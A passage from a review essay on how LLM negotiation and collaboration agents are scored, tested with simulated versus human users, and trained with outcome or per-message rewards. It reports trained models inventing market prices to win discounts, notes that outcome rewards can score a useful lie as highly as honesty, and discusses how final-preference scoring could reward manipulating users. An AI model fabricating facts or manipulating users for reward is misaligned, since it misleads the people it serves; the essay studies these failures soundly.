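*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds fairness into the reference point. Its method, SocialRL, trains a small LLM to negotiate for a user against an agent with different interests. Because the two sides don't share a reward, each one's ideal result is usually to take everything, which is a poor guide to what a good negotiator could achieve.

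One of their games is Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. The program lists every division and keeps those that are Pareto-efficient and envy-free. A player's reference point is the most that player gets in any of the remaining divisions.

For example, suppose the players divide one book, two hats and one ball. Player 1 values the book at 6, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2. Player 2 values the book at 2, each hat at 3 and the ball at 2. Five of the twelve possible divisions are Pareto-efficient.

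| Player 1 receives | Player 1's points | Player 2's points | Free from envy | Player 1's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | No | 0.00 |
| Book | 6 | 8 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Book and ball | 8 | 6 | Yes | 0.68 |
| Book, ball and one hat | 9 | 3 | No | 0.85 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | No | 1.00 |

With two players, a division is free from envy when each gets at least half of what the whole collection is worth to them, which is 5 points here. Each player's reference is therefore 8 points, but these come from different divisions, so the players can't both reach their references in the same game.

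Sometimes no division meets both conditions, such as when the only valuable item is a hat that both players want. The program then chooses the Pareto-efficient division that minimizes the envy of the more envious player.

Hua and colleagues use a different rule for a job interview game, in which a worker and a recruiter negotiate over salary, holiday, position, workplace and company. The program checks all of the roughly 10,000 possible agreements and picks the one with the highest utility for the worse-off side. If several tie, it picks the one with the highest total utility. This rule would select B from the mediator's plans above.

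The reward in the last column of the table comes from an S-shaped curve. If $z$ is the player's points as a share of the maximum, $m$ is the reference point on the same scale and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sigma\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right) - \sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right) - \sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}$$

The curve is steepest at the reference point, so the reward depends on how difficult the game is. Six points earn 0.35 in this game but would earn 0.54 in one where six was the player's best fair result.

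However, the reward keeps rising as an agent takes more than its share of the best fair division. Player 1 earns 0.68 for that division and 0.85 for taking a hat as well, which leaves player 2 with 3 points. Hua and colleagues say that the curve preserves the ranking of outcomes within a game. The fair reference therefore makes scores from easy and hard games more comparable, but doesn't reward an agent for being fair.

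Their price negotiations use no fair reference. The buyer's reward depends on where the agreed price falls within a range, and the designer's choice of endpoints can matter more than the price. Suppose a seller lists a bicycle at $120 but would accept as little as $60, while the buyer hopes to pay $80 but would go up to $100. They agree on $90. The buyer scores 0.25 in the Marketplace game, where the range runs from the lowest price the seller would accept to the highest the buyer would pay, and 0.75 in the Craigslist game, where it runs from the buyer's target to the listed price.

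### Arithmetic and judgement

Once a designer has supplied the utilities, the reference point and the scale, the program computes the rest, so anyone who runs it will get the same optimum, worst decision and average for random proposals. Even the value of 50 for an unseen cell in Assignment is calculated from how the program draws the fits.

The right reference point depends on what researchers want to learn. Pooled knowledge suits a test of how well agents share and use what they know. The full truth is better for measuring how well a user ended up, since a guest with an allergy suffers whether or not anyone could have known about it. Limited talk is the fairest standard for an agent that may ask only a few questions, though researchers will usually have to approximate it.

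Other choices are value judgements that can't be computed, including how to weigh one user against another and how heavily to penalise an impossible plan. Some are easy to overlook. For example, Wang and colleagues multiply a guest's rating by $n + 0.2n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the number of ingredients, to encourage agents to cook more complex dishes. If a guest rates two dishes 5, the one with four ingredients contributes 28 points and the one with nine contributes 72.

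Researchers can make these judgements easier to challenge by publishing each person's utility, the total, and the best, worst and random values. A reader who cares most about the worse-off user could then rescore plans A and B without running the conversations again. But the reader still wouldn't know what the agents would have done if instructed to protect that user.

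## Do the scores hold for real people?

An assistant with a high score may still serve real people badly, even if everyone accepts the benchmark's optimum and scale. An LLM often plays the user in these games, and it may not behave as a person would. The designer also decides what the user wants, so even human players pursue assigned goals rather than their own.

DialOp is a useful place to start, because Lin and colleagues ran it both with and without human players.

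| Who played | Dialogues | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in every role | 409 | About 90% of the maximum in Assignment and Planning, close to 100% in Mediation |
| GPT-3 as the assistant, 13 people as its partners | 77 | Lower scores and longer dialogues |
| GPT-3 in every role | Same games as the human pairs | Lower scores still, and again longer dialogues |

Lin and colleagues selected human players in a way that favours high scores. They screened online workers with a survey, judged by hand which players cooperated well, and invited those players back for more games. The results with GPT-3 as the assistant come from only 13 people, who played about six games each.

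Lin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people compensated for a weak assistant, but GPT-3 may simply have been a bad user. The comparison shows that people were better partners than GPT-3, but it doesn't show that they did more than an ordinary user would. A simulated user that answered every question correctly but never volunteered information would help separate the two explanations.

### Why self-play could rank models wrongly

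If people compensate for an assistant's shortfalls, the gap between two assistants may shrink or even reverse. Suppose that with a passive user, assistant X reaches 60% of the optimum and assistant Y reaches 70%. If people make up half of each shortfall, the scores become 80% and 85%, so the gap halves but the order stays the same.

But people can only make up for mistakes they notice. Suppose agent X tends to ignore requests, which a user sees at once, while agent Y tends to overlook good flights the user has never heard of. If people make up 60% of X's shortfall but only 20% of Y's, X's score rises from 60% to 84% and Y's from 70% to 76%.

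Self-play also pairs each model with itself rather than with a shared partner, so a model could rank first because it plays the user well, which doesn't help a real user. Researchers can avoid this by pairing every assistant with the same simulated user, though that user still isn't a person.

DialOp's results can't show whether self-play ranks models correctly, because Lin and colleagues tested only one model, GPT-3. The project's website has results for no other model, and a brief search of preprints found no DialOp results for newer ones. The best evidence on simulated users therefore comes from other tasks.

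### Customers who are too easy to help

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and human users were still scarce. Two 2026 studies made such comparisons using τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The customer knows what they want, such as a refund, and the agent has the company's database and rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database has changed as expected. Each task is scored right or wrong rather than by distance from an optimum, but the customer and agent do have to combine what they know.

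In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to act as the customers in all 165 tasks. They then had 31 LLMs play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent each time. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose LLMs than with people.

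The simulated customers wrote differently from people. The table shows how often GPT-4o did certain things when it played the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at the start, so the agent had less need to ask for them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The researchers didn't change one habit at a time, so the study doesn't show which habit matters most. Correcting all the habits at once is hard. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

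Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 shop tasks according to how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. They took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50% by design.

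| Customers | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| All US participants | 45.2% |
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |
| Standard American English, aged 55 and over | 52.1% |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 and over | 33.4% |

The simulated average was close to the average for all US participants and almost identical to the one for speakers of Standard American English. It was a much worse guide to how well the agent would serve speakers of African American Vernacular English. (The last row comes from only 22 people.)

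Success rates with the simulated customer also poorly predicted success with people at individual levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with GPT-4o, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. Part of this gap could be luck. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of five failures in a row, so the tasks with five failures will include some that are easier than they look. Luck is less likely to explain the result for tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, though each level has only three tasks.

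The choice of simulator also affects scores. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the simulator could therefore raise an agent's benchmark score by about nine points.

People's judgments of which conversations had succeeded also differed from the scoring program's. In Zhou and colleagues' study, customers considered the conversation successful in 70.6% of the cases the program scored as failures, and said that 33% of those it scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither set of judgments was always right, since the customers couldn't see the database and later audits found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

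### Good advice that people didn't use

Working with people raised GPT-3's scores in DialOp, but it can also make a good model look much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK imagined having symptoms from one of ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

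| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| LLM given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first row is a centralised baseline like those in the previous tests of LLM teams. The score fell by about 26 percentage points from that baseline to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the final answer. Researchers read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants had left important information out of their opening message. Only seven of those 16 added more symptoms later.

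Participants also had trouble recognising good advice. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than choosing at random from the LLMs' suggestions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with LLMs. These simulated patients did better than people, and their results varied less and only weakly predicted people's results. A benchmark with simulated patients would have missed the problem in the tested LLMs. Those LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

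The contrast with DialOp may be partly due to what users saw in each study. In Planning and Mediation, DialOp displays a score for each proposal, so a user can hardly overlook a good itinerary. The medical participants had no indication of which of the LLM's suggestions was right. DialOp's human scores may therefore overstate how well people would do if they had to judge the proposals themselves.

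### How well can a simulator rank assistants?

The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), who collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine LLMs to solve a maths problem or write a document. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, with or without a profile of how a particular person wrote and behaved, and sometimes what they knew or wanted.

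| | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with human ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with human ratings, profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Words per message, people | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, no profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Cost per conversation, people | $5.33 | $6.50 |
| Cost per conversation, profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |

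These are rank correlations across 27 groups of conversations, each with one assistant and one level of difficulty or type of document. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.77 means the simulator and the people rank about 79% of pairs of groups in the same order. Without a profile, that figure is about 72%. For documents, a profile raises it from about 69% to 75%.

Simulators are useful for finding assistants that are much worse than the rest, but less useful for choosing between good ones. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants on writing documents, 17 got conversation ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. A simulator that puts a quarter of pairs in the wrong order can't reliably rank assistants whose ratings are that close.

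The correlations may also be too high. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation, so the simulator had information about it that nobody would have in advance. Researchers can reasonably reuse the profiles to test new assistants, as Dou and colleagues did, but they would first need real conversations from the kind of people they want to simulate.

Simulated partners can also hide an assistant's failure to adapt. In the reference game in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of people succeeded in nearly every round and pairs of models in about 95% of rounds. People became more efficient as they got to know each other's descriptions, averaging 3.93 turns per success in the first 20 rounds but 2.56 over the whole session. The models took about two turns throughout because they relied on exhaustive descriptions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026),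 people who played with an AI often proposed short names for the objects, but the AI didn't adopt them, a problem that would never show up in a test between two models that both use long descriptions.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. At Dou and colleagues' prices, one human conversation costs as much as about 60 simulated ones, so this would be much cheaper than using people throughout. Nobody appears to have done this for a benchmark with a computable best decision, such as Wang and colleagues' or the one in *Let's Have a Conversation*.

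### Wants that form during the conversation

Assigned preferences remain a problem even when the users are real people. In Planning, a human user could list all ten assigned preferences in the first message. A good strategy for the assistant is therefore to ask for the list, but few people planning a day in an unfamiliar city could supply one.

John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade (1999) wrote that people can construct their preferences as they choose, and called for a "building code" for measuring those preferences. If they are right, what a user wants at the end of a conversation depends partly on which options they saw and what the assistant said about them, so there may be no fixed optimum at the start for a solver to find.

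*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested a related idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or material, participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The study didn't check whether they would stick to those preferences, so some may have answered only because the researchers asked again.

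Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers start by knowing only some of what they want. The assistant can learn some preferences by asking, but must show examples or explain a technical feature to bring out others. After up to five turns, it searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The shopper succeeds by choosing a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

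Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, but shoppers chose it only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% when it could learn every preference by asking and 27.7% when some required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested explained technical features without being asked. As in the medical study, good suggestions didn't always lead to good decisions. On clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in its recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time, because the assistant's report was incomplete or they didn't fully know what they wanted.

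This benchmark is more realistic than one where users can answer every question, but its simulated shoppers discover preferences that the hidden item has already determined, rather than forming them as they talk. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise a preference, which the simulated shoppers never do.

Better simulation can't solve the problem of users changing their minds. In the invented city with the jazz cellar and the palace, the user subtracts 3 points per kilometre, and the best itinerary goes from the cellar to the palace to the park. Suppose the assistant describes a riverside path to the café, and the user realises they like walking and would now subtract only 1 point per kilometre. The cellar, the park and the café are then worth 18 − 4 = 14 points, compared with 15 − 2 = 13 for the route through the palace. The user chooses the longer walk, but DialOp's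 method would still score it 0.75, based on the original preferences.

Scoring the decision by the user's final preferences would raise this score to 1.00, but it would also reward an assistant for manipulating the user into liking whatever it had found. An assistant that had never looked up the palace could get the same score by praising the walk until the user gave in. Scoring by the original preferences, however, penalises an assistant for helping someone learn what they like. To tell learning from manipulation, researchers would have to look at the conversation or ask the user after the trip whether they were glad they went.

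### When assigned preferences are reasonable

Lin and colleagues can defend assigned preferences as necessary for an objective score. Ratings based on people's own preferences are much noisier, because people differ in what they want and how they rate it. Dou and colleagues compared 186 pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant. The two people gave different ratings in 78.5% of the pairs, and their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9%. With assigned preferences, two assistants can help exactly the same user, so a difference in their scores can't be due to one user being harder to please.

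Saracay and colleagues' hidden item is a compromise, since it reflects a real customer's choice. But the customer might have been just as happy with another sweater, which the benchmark would count as a failure.

Some real tasks come close to having preferences that are fixed in advance:

- A customer returning an order usually knows which item they want to send back and whether they want a refund or a replacement.
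- A manager allocating jobs may have to meet a deadline with staff whose hours and skills are already known.
- An employee booking a work trip may have a fixed meeting time, a budget and a company policy that settles most of the trade-offs.

The scores are less certain to hold for assigning reviewers. Organisers may have firm opinions about who fits which paper, but a colleague's explanation could change their minds. The scores are even less certain to hold for choosing holidays, clothes and gifts, because people often find out what they want by looking at the options.

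Medical advice shows that fixed goals aren't enough. The right response to a medical emergency depends very little on the patient's preferences, and doctors had agreed in advance on the answer to each of Bean and colleagues' scenarios. Participants still left out symptoms and overlooked good suggestions.

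## What happens when the score is used for training

A program that scores decisions can also help train the agents that make them. The agents play many games, and training makes them more likely to repeat what they did in the high-scoring ones. If all the talk that matters affects the decision, agents trained this way should get better at both talking and deciding.

### One reward for a whole conversation

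Suppose agent 2 in the reviewer game sends three messages: a greeting, Ben's score of 20 on paper 2, and "Ben is far better on paper 1." The pair reaches the optimal 225. Only the last message changed the plan, but all three get the same reward because it is based on the final decision, so training encourages the greeting as much as the useful comparison. In another game, agent 2 might send the same comparison to a partner who miscalculates and settles for 170, and training could then discourage it. This is the *credit assignment problem*: it is hard to tell which of many actions led to a reward that arrives only at the end.

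Averaging over many games helps, because games with useful messages score higher on average, but small effects take many games to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a message that raises the score by 0.05 can be distinguished from chance after about 140 games, half with the message and half without. A message that raises it by 0.01 takes about 3,600 games.

Research on credit assignment for LLMs has focused mainly on single models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on the topic, and only six involve several agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, finds that methods for crediting individual messages are especially rare.

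### Copying the better games

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) was an early test of training on the score. It used Deal or No Deal, the game with books, hats and balls that SocialRL later used. Two players chat about how to divide five to seven items, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the two lists don't add up to exactly the items available, both players score zero.

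The researchers could make the game cooperative or competitive by changing one number. If player 1's items are worth $X$ to player 1 and player 2's are worth $Y$ to player 2, player 1's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and player 2's is $Y + \lambda X$. When $\lambda$ is 1, both players receive the total, as in a decision-oriented dialogue. When it is 0, the game is semi-competitive: each player wants the best items but still needs a deal. When it is −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. The table uses three divisions from the earlier example with one book, two hats and one ball.

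| Player 1 receives | $X$ | $Y$ | Player 1's reward, $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = -1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book and ball | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Book, ball and one hat | 9 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the cooperative reward makes player 1 prefer to leave both hats to player 2.

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 by having it play 500 games against itself. They kept the dialogues in which a player's reward was above average, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. The filter keeps or discards whole dialogues, so the model copies the idle remarks in a good game along with the useful ones.

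| | Semi-competitive, self-play | Semi-competitive, with people | Cooperative, self-play | Cooperative, with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Score after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Agreements before training | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Agreements after ten rounds | 96.4% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-efficient deals after ten rounds | 46.0% | 49.0% | 89.6% | 38.0% |

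Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 with people. These multiples are large mainly because GPT-3.5 started near zero. The best possible averages in self-play are 7.5 points in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one, so training took the model from about 5% of the maximum to about 80%. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8, respectively, without this training.

The multiple is smallest in cooperative games with people because the untrained model already scored higher there, not because the trained model did worse. People guided the untrained model, for example by suggesting which items to propose, just as they seem to have helped GPT-3 in DialOp. They had less reason to help in the semi-competitive game, where the untrained model scored only 0.8.

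The model mostly learned to complete the game. At first, 93% of its games against itself ended without a deal, so any game worth one point was above average, and the filter selected for agreement rather than good deals. In semi-competitive self-play, an agreement was worth about 6 points before and after training (the average score divided by the agreement rate). When the model played the semi-competitive game with people, more training was no longer linked to higher scores once Liao and colleagues left out the games without a deal. They conclude that almost all the improvement came from completing more games. That may be slightly too strong for cooperative self-play, where the same calculation gives about 10 points per agreement before training and 13 after.

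A model can also learn to complete a game from another model's games. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 once on successful cooperative games that GPT-4 had played, GPT-3.5 scored 11.3 in self-play and 11.0 with people, nearly as high as after many rounds of training on its own games.

The 11.6 with people was also a peak, and scores had fallen by the tenth round, when only 64% of cooperative games with people ended in agreement. If those games were typical, even a perfect deal in every game that reached agreement would have brought the average to only about 9.6 points.

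### What happened to the language

The agents' messages improved in some ways. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to count messages that misstated the player's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% in semi-competitive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones. GPT-4's judgments matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 messages. Breaches of the rules, such as sending a message and a proposal at the same time, fell to less than 1% of games.

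The reward also made cooperative dialogues much longer, and the players often shared their exact values. Semi-competitive dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. Self-play gave the model little reason to be brief, because its partner was a copy of itself that processed every word. Human partners sometimes didn't read the long messages to the end and then submitted a list that didn't match.

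Under strict competition, the model learned to submit the items that its opponent should receive rather than its own. Two copies that both do this can still reach a deal because their lists add up, but a copy playing a person usually can't. In preliminary tests, about 95% of these games with people ended without agreement. The messages could be in ordinary English even though the convention behind them worked only with another copy.

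### Paying for useful messages

Researchers can reward messages directly instead of waiting for the final score. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a version of *Among Us*, a game in which the crew of a ship must identify an impostor. After each message, they asked every crew member whom it would vote for, and rewarded the speaker if the message had moved the others towards the real impostor. They also trained the listeners to predict the impostor from the discussion. Crews trained this way won about twice as often as crews trained with standard reinforcement learning.

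*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of a message exactly. Its method, CoSIR, trains models on a game with four options, such as four possible sites for a warehouse. Each option has five attributes, rated −1, 0 or +1, and the best option has the highest total. Two to four agents each see part of the table and discuss it in ordinary language. Another LLM and some fixed rules extract the ratings that each message reports or requests.

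Given the ratings an agent knows, a program calculates the probability that each option is best. The *surprisal* of the correct option $y^*$ is high when the agent considers it unlikely. Adding this up over $n$ agents gives the team's surprisal:

$$\Phi = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

where $K_i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen or heard. A message is worth the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 0.2 to 0.4 for one listener and from 0.5 to 0.8 for another, it is worth 1 + 0.68 = 1.68 bits. Repeating it to listeners who already know it is worth nothing.

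CoSIR rewards three kinds of behaviour:

- *Sharing.* A reported rating earns its value in bits, scaled down by 30% because listeners miss some messages. It must be true, and the speaker must have seen it or heard it from someone. Every reported rating costs 0.01, and an invented one costs another 0.04.
- *Requesting.* A question earns what a truthful answer would be worth, up to 2 bits, multiplied by the probability that the agent with the answer will get another turn. The reward doesn't depend on whether that agent actually replies.
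- *Using information.* Agents also answer in private. They earn the probability that their chosen option is best, given what they know, plus the proportion of the options' totals that they added up correctly.

The reward for private answers does not penalise an agent for evidence it has not seen. If the ratings it has seen favour the wrong option, choosing that option still earns a high reward. This reward therefore covers only the agent's reasoning, while the rewards for sharing and requesting information address the gaps in what it has seen.

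At each turn, the model writes 16 messages for the same conversation, and the program scores all of them before picking one at random to continue. The differences between their scores therefore come from the messages, not from what a partner does later. The program also attaches each reward to the relevant words, so a useful rating and a pointless repetition in the same message get different rewards.

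### Does it beat rewarding the outcome?

Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with a version that used the same game and starting models but rewarded only the team's final result. They tested both on seven other tasks, including HiddenBench, where the shared facts point to a wrong answer. The table shows percentage scores.

| Model | Test | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
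| Qwen3-8B | HiddenBench | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of all seven | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | HiddenBench | 64.6 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average of all seven | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HiddenBench | 33.8 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Average of all seven | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR beat the outcome reward in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and test, with one tie. Many of the differences are small. On *Silo-Bench*, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 68.9 with CoSIR and 68.3 with the outcome reward, well within the variation between runs. The consistency across models and tests is better evidence than any single result. HiddenBench is the test most like the training game, because in 45% of the training games the ratings that everyone sees favour a wrong option.

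The conversations improved modestly. After training, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts on HiddenBench, up from 68.5%. In one game, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two of them never mentioned their private facts, and the team chose a building with half its roof missing. After training, both shared them in the first round, and the team chose the right site.

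An LLM judge also looked for faults in the conversations of all three models on three of the tests. The share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. But the share with needless repetition stayed at about 85%, even though CoSIR penalizes every rating an agent reports. The penalty is tiny compared with the rewards, and facts in ordinary discussions are harder to count than ratings in a table.

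The comparison doesn't isolate the value of rewarding messages, because the outcome-only version also lacks the rewards for private answers. CoSIR's advantage could therefore come partly from practice at adding up evidence. The gain on a mathematics test fits that explanation, though it could also come from agents correcting each other more often.

The outcome-only version also had much less feedback to learn from. CoSIR trains for three rounds of 60 games each. In a game with four agents and four rounds of discussion, it scores 16 candidate messages at each of 16 turns, or 256 messages, whereas the outcome-only version gets one result for the whole conversation. If the outcome-only version used the same 180 games, as the procedure's description implies, it had far too few to detect small effects. The experiment is good evidence that CoSIR learns more from a small number of games, but it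 doesn't show that outcome rewards would still be worse after thousands of games.

### Training on the final deal alone

SocialRL gives an idea of what outcome rewards can do with more training. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on six games, using only a reward at the end of each. Training ran for up to 200 steps of 144 samples, or up to 28,800 samples per game. A second model, called a *critic*, learned to predict the final reward from a partly finished game. If the prediction rises after a message, the message gets credit before the game is over.

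| Game | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist (agreeing a price) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Calendar (choosing a meeting time) | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
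| Marketplace (agreeing a price) | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

These are large gains for a small model. Hua and colleagues say in their summary that the model matches or exceeds the GPT-5 family in each game, but GPT-5.5 did better in five of the six.

On Craigslist, training on the final reward alone failed to improve the original model, which almost never opened with an offer below its target price. Training can't reinforce a strategy that the model doesn't use. For both price games, Hua and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on example negotiations first. Liao and colleagues had earlier had a similar problem with two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, which earned too few points in the first round to learn from.

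Training on one game also did not always improve scores on the others. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on Calendar lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. When Hua and colleagues trained a single model on all six games in turn, its average score was 0.627 with an order chosen to limit such drops and 0.562 with roughly the opposite order.

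### Partners the model has never met

SocialRL's test scenarios were new to the model, but Hua and colleagues don't say whether the three test opponents were also new, so their results can't show how well the training works with unfamiliar partners.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers. The reward came at the end of each negotiation and was based on the value of the deal, with small deductions for badly formatted turns and long negotiations. They then tested each seller against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. With the same learning rate for every size, the gain ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. Tripling the learning rate gave the two smallest models clearer gains.

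At ten times the original learning rate, the smallest model's average score rose by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against the Claude buyer. That gap was at most 0.079 for the other versions of the model. The buyers in training were also GPT models, so it may have learned what works on that family. Its writing became much worse even though its average score rose. In 92% of its turns, fragments of the code for its formal offer appeared in the message to the buyer, and 53% of its turns began with "I appreciate".

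### The talk that pays

Training on outcome rewards can teach a model to reveal private information or to hide it, depending on the game. In Liao and colleagues' cooperative game, where both players gain from a good division, the model learned to reveal its exact values. A buyer who reveals a limit in SocialRL's price games pays more, and the model learned to hide it. Before training, 62% of its opening messages in Marketplace revealed the buyer's maximum price or budget, and after training almost none did.

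This is what a user would want from a negotiator, but some of the other new habits are worse. On Craigslist, the fine-tuned model began to cite market prices, and it made some of them up because the game supplied none. The examples introduced this habit, and the final reward could not penalise it, since a discount scores the same whether a false price or a good argument won it. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, a player who misdescribes the agreed division usually ends up with no deal. An outcome reward discourages false statements only when they lead to worse outcomes, whereas CoSIR can penalise an invented rating even if it leads the team to the right option.

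CoSIR can do this because its game has a table that a program can check each statement against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. *The Trace Is the State*, by a different team (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), proposes one alternative, C3, which replaces one message, plays out the rest of the conversation and compares the final rewards. In the reviewer game, C3 could replace "Ben is far better on paper 1" with a greeting and measure how often the pair still reached 225.

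C3 needs only the final score, so it could work with any of DialOp's games, though replaying conversations takes more computing. With two agents and four replays per message, its ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 replays, compared with 0.29 for a critic like the one in SocialRL. Training with C3 also produced better results than the stronger of two existing methods. But C3 scores messages only by their outcome, so a useful lie can score as high as an honest message.

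*Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) assigns credit to individual words, using what agents said later in the conversation to judge what they wrote earlier.

Outcome rewards are enough to raise scores substantially if the model already succeeds sometimes and has enough games to learn from. Rewarding useful messages probably speeds up learning, and is the more promising way to get agents to share what they know. The evidence that it improves final results is weaker, because nobody has compared CoSIR with an outcome reward that had the same amount of feedback.

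### What people thought of the trained agents

Chen et al. and Hua et al. tested their trained models only with other models. Liao et al. recruited 60 online workers, who played 1,175 games, but measured points and agreements rather than what the workers thought of their partner. The workers also earned most of their pay from points, so they had a reason to put up with an annoying partner that made good deals.

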